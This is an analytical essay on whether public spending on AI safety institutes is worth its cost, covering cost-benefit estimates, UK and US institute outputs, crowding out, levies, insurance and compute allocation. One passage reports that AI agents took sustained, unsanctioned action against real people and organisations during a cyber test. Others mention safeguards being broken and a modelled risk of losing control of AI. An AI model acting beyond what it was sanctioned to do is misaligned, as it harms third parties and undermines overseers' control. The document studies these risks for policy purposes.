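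Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

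Their proposed programme would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value that as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the 330 million Americans, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of them on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
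- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7 per cent, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though each of these assumptions is cautious. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

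The cautious version has less room for error than this suggests. The programme breaks even at a cut in risk of about 0.06 points, so it would not cover its cost if it achieved only half of the assumed 0.1. Shulman and Thornley say a full defence of the 0.1 would take more space than they have, and the figure rests on a judgement, which may well be reasonable, rather than a measurement. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of them.

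Their programme is also mostly about disease. A pandemic plan from the Biden administration accounts for over half of the itemised cost, and another $122 billion would pay for a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new germs. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, about 3 per cent of the itemised total. A finding that the whole programme is worthwhile doesn't show that each part is worthwhile.

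The AI part can be tested separately, though. With the same cautious values, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1 per cent this decade, so the spending would have to remove only about one seven-hundredth of that risk.

That result doesn't hold for ever larger sums, because safety measures reduce one another's effect. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early warning would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25.

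Lowering the risk also benefits other countries. A project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Sharing matters even more to Australia, which has about a twelfth as many citizens to protect as the United States. If Australia paid for such a project alone, most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

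### How far to trust the inputs

Nobody can check the probabilities against past cases, since AI has never caused a global catastrophe. Surveys of researchers don't solve this problem. Shulman and Thornley mention that small changes in wording led to implausibly different answers in an earlier survey. Knowing how to build an AI system also doesn't make someone good at forecasting how society will use it.

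They reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This argument works well for cheap measures. A government that doesn't know whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent can still fund a $10 billion programme that is worth its cost at either level. The argument works less well for spending 1 per cent of GDP, because the best amount in Jones's model falls to zero at the lower end of his range.

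When budgets are very small, the reply can justify almost any program. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills every American by one in 40 million. No conceivable evidence could distinguish that reduction from one in 400 million, or from a slight increase in the risk. A government that accepted such claims without asking how the money would reduce the risk would have little reason to refuse anyone else who promised to prevent a catastrophe.

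The effectiveness of spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones lets the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99 per cent, which comes close to admitting that nobody knows it. He reports that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in 65 per cent of his runs, but each run is a combination of assumed values, so this isn't a 65 per cent chance that such spending is right. The 8.1 per cent average isn't necessarily the best budget either, because a government has to choose one amount without knowing which run it is in, and the best single amount can differ from the average of the best amounts for each run.

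His formula also assumes that more spending never raises risk. But a safety project could raise it by making AI more capable, or by reassuring people about a system that deserves more suspicion. If there is some chance of this, the expected benefit is smaller than the formula implies and could be negative.

Another doubt is whether the value of life, which economists derive from risks of around 1 in 10,000, holds for much larger risks. A person who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and may not be able to find $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar people give up reduces their well-being more than the last.

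For realistic programmes, the extrapolation from wage studies is small. A 1 per cent risk over ten years is about 10 in 10,000 a year. A programme that removed a tenth of it would lower each person's yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, which is the size of risk that wage studies measure. Growiec and Prettner's 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction is much further from the risks workers have faced.

Another question is whether a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 1 per cent of people. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, and Jones treats them as equally bad. But as he acknowledges in the earlier paper, many people feel that extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason. People can have children who outlive them, so a species can survive many separate risks to individuals, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once. If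 they are right, the usual value of a statistical life is too low to use for extinction risk.

### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Another objection is that, even if AI safety is worth $10 million per life saved, the same money could save more lives elsewhere. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, recommends some charities that save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, mostly by preventing diseases such as malaria. At that price, $10 million would save 2,000 people.

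On Jones's baseline, spending a year's American GDP would save lives at about $34 million each if only Americans count, or about $1.4 million each if everyone in the world does. Shulman and Thornley's programme looks much cheaper per life. If it cut the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000, which is closer to the charities' cost per life. Their $10 billion for AI safety would match the charities if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.04 points, about 26 times the reduction it needs to pass the cautious American cost-benefit test.

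One reply is that the comparison applies to almost everything a rich country does. The US Department of Transportation spends millions of dollars per life saved on safer roads, and few people want it to buy mosquito nets instead. Governments give priority to their own citizens and use the value of a statistical life because it reflects what those citizens would pay for their own safety. An AI safety programme that passes the test is at least as good a use of money as safer roads. But this reply won't satisfy someone who thinks governments should give more weight to people abroad.

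The charities also couldn't absorb the sums Jones has in mind. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, about as many as die worldwide from all causes. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before that, and each additional life would cost more to save. This reply fails for a budget the size of CAISI's, however, because good charities could easily use another $84 million.

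Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, while a death from malaria leaves humanity's future largely intact. Even a modest concern for future people therefore favours preventing extinction. However, part of the appeal of Shulman and Thornley's argument is that it asks voters to care only about people alive now, and anyone who uses this reply loses that advantage.

The charities' main advantage is evidence. Researchers have tested mosquito nets in randomised trials and counted the children who survived. To match the charities, CAISI's $84 million would have to save about 17,000 lives a year on average, which means lowering the yearly chance of human extinction by about one in 500,000. CAISI would have to explain how its work could have an effect of that size.

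## What does additional public money for AI safety buy?

A break-even calculation gives the effect an institute needs to have to justify its cost, and a model like Jones's assumes an effect. Neither measures what the next million pounds would change. Most of the available evidence is about outputs, such as the number of models an institute has tested, which are several steps removed from fewer hacks or a lower risk of catastrophe.

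### What the British institute has produced

The AI Security Institute has produced a lot for its size. Its director at the time, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse. Its staff also published an experiment on AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants and released free testing software that governments, companies and universities now use.

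In 2026 the AI Security Institute published test results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber attacks. The institute also awarded grants to 60 alignment projects from a fund to which the government and its partners have contributed £27 million.

Some of this work helps governments plan. For example, the institute measured how far open models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model.

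Testing has also caused trouble. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

### From findings to less harm

In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government claims that the institute's work with companies has helped to fix vulnerabilities before the systems came into wide use. It gives no figures for how many vulnerabilities the companies would have found anyway, or how often criminals could find others.

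The AI Security Institute has found that safeguards are improving. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier. The institute may well have contributed, but companies also have their own security teams and reasons to improve, and comparing two models can't separate the institute's contribution from theirs.

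A company can also release a model despite the institute's findings. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model even though the institute had found ways around the safeguards. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, the minister replied that the institute had tested the model before its launch, but didn't say what the institute had found. The minister added that the government had used the results to advise British companies on protecting themselves. This advice could reduce harm in Britain even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

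When a member of Parliament asked about the institute's assessment of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the AI minister Narayan (2026) answered that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a company fixed the problems the institute found.

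Official reviews don't provide the missing evidence. In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT named one achievement of the institute, publishing a report on trends in advanced AI. The only key indicator under the same heading, "technology you can trust", is the percentage of adults who recently came across harmful content or behaviour online. That percentage doesn't measure whether the institute has reduced other risks, such as the danger from AI-designed germs.

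*Science and innovation*, a list of the National Audit Office's work, includes a July 2026 audit of DSIT's accounts, but this was a financial audit, which checks whether the accounts are right, not what the money achieved. The office also carries out value-for-money studies, and one of the institute would be more useful here. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that the parliamentary committee he chairs had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting.

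CAISI has published fewer results than the British institute. The two tested an upgraded Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That finding may help the US government judge how far ahead American companies are, but as with the British results, nobody has shown how much harm the work prevented. The number of publications is a poor measure of CAISI's work, because the administration has stopped it from publishing some assessments.

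### Would more money buy proportionally more?

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to estimating the effect of additional funding. It asked specialists whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress in each of 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. It also asked whether solving each area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

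Of the 53 specialists who answered, 52 rated at least one area highly on both questions. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, which is the main work of the safety institutes.

These ratings are encouraging, but only three people rated tests of biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and only four rated hacking tests. About a tenth of the researchers who received the survey took part. They rated areas they work in, and people rarely think their own field has enough money. Their agreement that $10 million would bring progress also doesn't show how much the risk would fall. Britain's extra £120 million is about 16 times that sum, and the last $10 million may achieve less than the first.

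Larger grants could also succeed in areas where small ones may be wasted. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that specialists considered important but thought would need more than $10 million. These include protecting AI models from theft and tampering, and working out how models reason internally.

Hiring is a more immediate limit. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, while the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. With an extra £40 million a year, the institute could hire about 150 people on salaries of £145,000, assuming each cost 1.8 times their salary (IFP's multiplier for CAISI). That would more than double its technical staff, provided it could find enough good candidates.

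Raising pay to attract recruits makes each one cost more than their own salary. Suppose an institute employs 100 people at £145,000 each and can hire another 50 only by raising everyone's pay by a fifth. The wage bill rises from £14.5 million to £26.1 million, so each recruit adds £232,000, which is 60 per cent more than the old salary.

The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that American government research spending raised scientists' pay, because the number of scientists can't grow quickly. Estimates of the spending's effect that ignore this could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Public money for AI safety would probably raise pay even more, because the field is small and new. Hiring from a company's safety team could also leave that company's models less safe.

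Computing is easier to buy, and tests need more of it than they used to. The institute found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing, so a test that uses little computing can miss a dangerous ability. Computing accounts for under $6 million of the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs. If tests needed ten times as much computing, the total would rise to about $135 million. More money would then buy more accurate tests, though not necessarily more of them. The institute has also released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which should save some money.

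A government can also get more from its money by funding work that companies neglect. IFP assigns few staff to measuring models' general abilities, because companies already do that well. Another test of how well a chatbot writes software would add little to what its developer publishes, but few companies have the secret information needed to test realistically whether a chatbot helps someone build a nuclear weapon.

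### Did Britain's budget win it early access?

Money is of limited use if the institute can't test a model before its public release. Companies grant early access voluntarily. Chaney attributed Britain's early access to Mythos to its institute's larger budget, but the minister in the Lords debate said that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access".

The two explanations partly overlap, since the budget pays for the staff whom developers respect. But money alone was probably not enough to secure access. The institute opened in 2023 with strong political support and recruited senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Britain has also signed broader agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that include commitments to work with the institute.

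The American institute is some evidence against Chaney's explanation, because it obtained access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024 on a much smaller budget. But both companies are American and have good reasons to cooperate with their own government, an advantage Australia can't copy. There are too few institutes to estimate how much access another A$10 million would buy.

An institute can also lose access to the newest models for reasons unrelated to its budget or skill. In June 2026 the US government restricted Mythos and Fable, and a member of the Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes' notice. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported that a House of Commons committee cited this and later limits on OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain may be unable to rely on its allies for such technology. An institute that loses access still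 has to pay its staff, who would have to work on older or open models.

### Why companies provide too little safety

The economic case for public money is that a company that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a company can spend £10 million on a method that would prevent £30 million of losses across the industry. If it has a quarter of the market, and half of the losses fall on people who aren't customers of any AI company, the method saves its customers less than £4 million. The company turns the project down, even though the country would gain a net £20 million from it.

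Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, gives two related reasons to expect AI developers to do too little safety research: their discoveries spread to competitors, and much of the cost comes at the start. A public institute could build a test for biological dangers once, instead of five companies each paying to build the same one. Trout also argues that competition for customers pushes companies to spend too much of their research money on things other than safety.

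### Would companies have paid anyway?

Public money achieves less if companies respond by spending less of their own. If a government spends £10 million on testing and companies cut their own testing by £6 million, the country gets only £4 million of extra testing.

The cost depends on who owns the companies. If raising the tax adds 25 per cent to the cost, the £10 million costs taxpayers £12.5 million. If the companies are British, the £6 million they save stays in the country, so the net cost to Britain is £6.5 million, or about £1.60 for each extra pound of testing. If they are American, British taxpayers spend more than £3 for each extra pound, and most of the saving goes to shareholders abroad. Britain mostly tests American models, so it has more reason than the United States to worry about subsidising foreign companies.

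Studies of other kinds of research disagree on whether public money adds to private spending. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that an American grant scheme for small companies replaced their own research spending dollar for dollar. But Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, estimated, mainly from changes in defence budgets, that a 10 per cent increase in public research money leads companies to spend about 4 per cent more of their own on research. Public research can lead companies to spend more by giving them new ideas to develop, but a grant for work they already planned just saves them money.

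The same institute can both encourage companies to spend more on safety and subsidize them. A published method for attacking safeguards may lead several companies to spend more on defending theirs, while free expert testing of a company's next model is closer to a subsidy. The trade body techUK asked for more money for the institute in its submission before the 2026 Budget. It praised the institute's expertise and international influence, but techUK's members also stand to benefit from work they don't have to pay for.

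An institute can limit the problem by testing for things companies don't, and by asking them to show their own results first. It could also charge them for testing.

### Taxpayers, developers or insurers

A fee for each test, or a levy on all large developers, would put the cost on those who create the risk. It would also avoid most of the economic cost of raising taxes. Developers would probably pass some of the charge on to customers, but the institutes' current budgets are so small that this would hardly affect the price of AI.

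Enforcement is the harder problem, because a company can avoid a fee for voluntary testing by refusing the test. The fee works only if testing is compulsory or the company has to pay anyway. A small country that charges too much for permission to sell a model also risks losing access to it. An institute that depends on a few companies for its income may hesitate to criticise them, though a levy set by law and collected by the treasury carries less of this risk than voluntary contributions.

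Mandatory insurance would involve private companies more directly. A developer worth £100 billion has little financial reason to care whether it causes £100 billion of damage or £1 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. If the law makes it insure against the larger sum, the insurer has a financial reason to prevent that damage. The insurer can inspect the developer, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse cover.

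Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, which would ideally own it jointly. This could also help with the shortage of research, because an insurer that pays for every developer's accidents benefits from a discovery whichever developer uses it.

Insurance can make people less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers reduce harm only under certain conditions, and that a broad mandate for routine risks would be worse than a narrow one. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Nobody has the claims records needed to price an AI catastrophe. Even if insurers could price one perfectly, they would have a financial reason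 to prevent losses only up to the policy limit, and they could not pay for human extinction. Mandatory insurance could therefore pay for some safety work, but governments would still need to assess the worst risks themselves.

### Paying in computing power

Safety researchers also need to run experiments on advanced models, and companies own most of the chips that can run these models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company should take extra computing power for safety from serving customers or from building more capable models.

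Gan's model covers a period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company uses half of its computing to develop more capable models, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a figure he takes from a scenario and does not estimate.

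A regulator then moves computing from other uses to safety research. It may take at most 11.5 per cent of the services customers would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If all the computing it moves comes from customers and most of it goes to safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Early research helps most because its discoveries make every later model safer.

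Computing for safety research can come from customers without delaying better models. Taking it from the development of new models gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous ability appears, but makes everyone wait longer for the finished system. Waiting loses more if most of the developers' computing can serve customers afterwards, and taking computing from customers is then the smaller loss. Gan puts the threshold at customers getting 63.5 per cent of all computing after the period ends. Below that, slowing development as well leads to a smaller loss than taking computing from customers alone.

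In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it would be cheaper to take computing from development than from customers. Taking a little from such a large share causes less delay, and in Gan's model development is the cheaper source even if customers could later use all of the computing.

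This is a reason for a government to consider requiring companies to devote some of their computing to safety instead of buying chips itself. The companies would then offer fewer services or release models later, and these losses wouldn't appear in any budget. Enforcement would be difficult, because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company could label capabilities research as safety research. Gan's result, a fall from 75 to 51 per cent, doesn't measure what safety research achieves either, because it depends, like Jones's results, on an assumed relation between the amount of research and the risk.

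### When one country pays and others benefit

A government that pays for safety research faces the same problem as a company, since much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Suppose a new testing method costs £50 million and prevents £1 billion of losses worldwide, spread across countries in proportion to their output. Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output, so it would save £30 million and lose money by paying alone. Australia would save around £16 million. The United States would save about £260 million, so it should pay for the method even if nobody else contributes, and the smaller countries can wait until it does.

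*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) found that the larger members of NATO tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. AI safety institutes don't fit this pattern, because Britain's has a much bigger budget than America's.

Britain may be acting out of generosity, but it also gets some benefits that it doesn't have to share. Its officials can learn about a dangerous model before the public does and warn British hospitals and banks. It also gets the advice for regulators and the influence over standards that Chaney wants for Australia. Most of the value of the institute's free testing software, however, goes to other countries. An appraisal for the British taxpayer should count the unshared benefits in full and only Britain's share of the rest, unless the government decides to value benefits to foreigners too.

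Shared testing reduces costs for everyone. If ten institutes each spend £5 million building the same test, nine of them waste most of their money. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share research. An international network of institutes has since run joint exercises on AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks, and met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss common methods. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good testing practice and share research findings.

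An agreement to share AI safety testing with Britain may be worth more to Australia than its modest cost. Australia could run British tests, adapt them to its own needs and spend its own money on something that Britain doesn't cover. But a company may let one institute test an unreleased model without allowing it to pass on the results, and governments keep tests about biological and nuclear weapons secret.

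Countries that share tests still have an incentive to let others pay. If Australia can use British tests whatever it contributes, it gains by contributing little. Countries have solved this problem for other kinds of research by fixing contributions in advance. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, charges its members roughly in proportion to their national income. A joint testing fund could do the same and give paying members earlier access to the results.

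### What public research has returned

Since nobody has measured the return on AI safety spending, the nearest evidence is the return on public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied large changes in American research budgets since the Second World War, choosing those that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy so that booms and recessions wouldn't distort the results. More money for civilian research raised productivity, though only after several years. They estimated annual returns of well over 100 per cent, which means each extra dollar eventually raised output by more than a dollar a year.

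That is several times the 25 to 40 per cent that Fortune quoted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* notes that estimates vary wildly with the method and data, and that researchers have rarely established rigorously enough what would have happened without the money.

Even if the high estimate is right for research in general, there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to a safety institute. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity, which would barely change if an institute prevented an attack. They found no similar gain from defence research, whose main purpose is also protection. Defence research has benefits that productivity doesn't measure, and the same may be true of AI safety.

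An institute's work also differs from the kind of spending that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied. Much of it is testing, and the results for one model lose value when the developer replaces it a few months later, whereas a discovery in chemistry can be useful for decades. Alignment research grants and new testing methods are closer to what Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, but most of the gains from them could go to other countries.

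Governments could get better evidence of what safety grants buy by comparing applicants who narrowly win them with those who narrowly miss. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) did this for companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. The two groups were otherwise similar, so later differences were probably due to the money. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital.

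According to Beaumont, the British institute's funding programmes drew thousands of proposals in 2025, so the institute could make the same comparison. If the teams that narrowly missed out did nearly as much safety research with money from elsewhere, the grants bought little additional research. If they gave up or moved to other subjects, a larger fund would probably buy research that nobody else would pay for.
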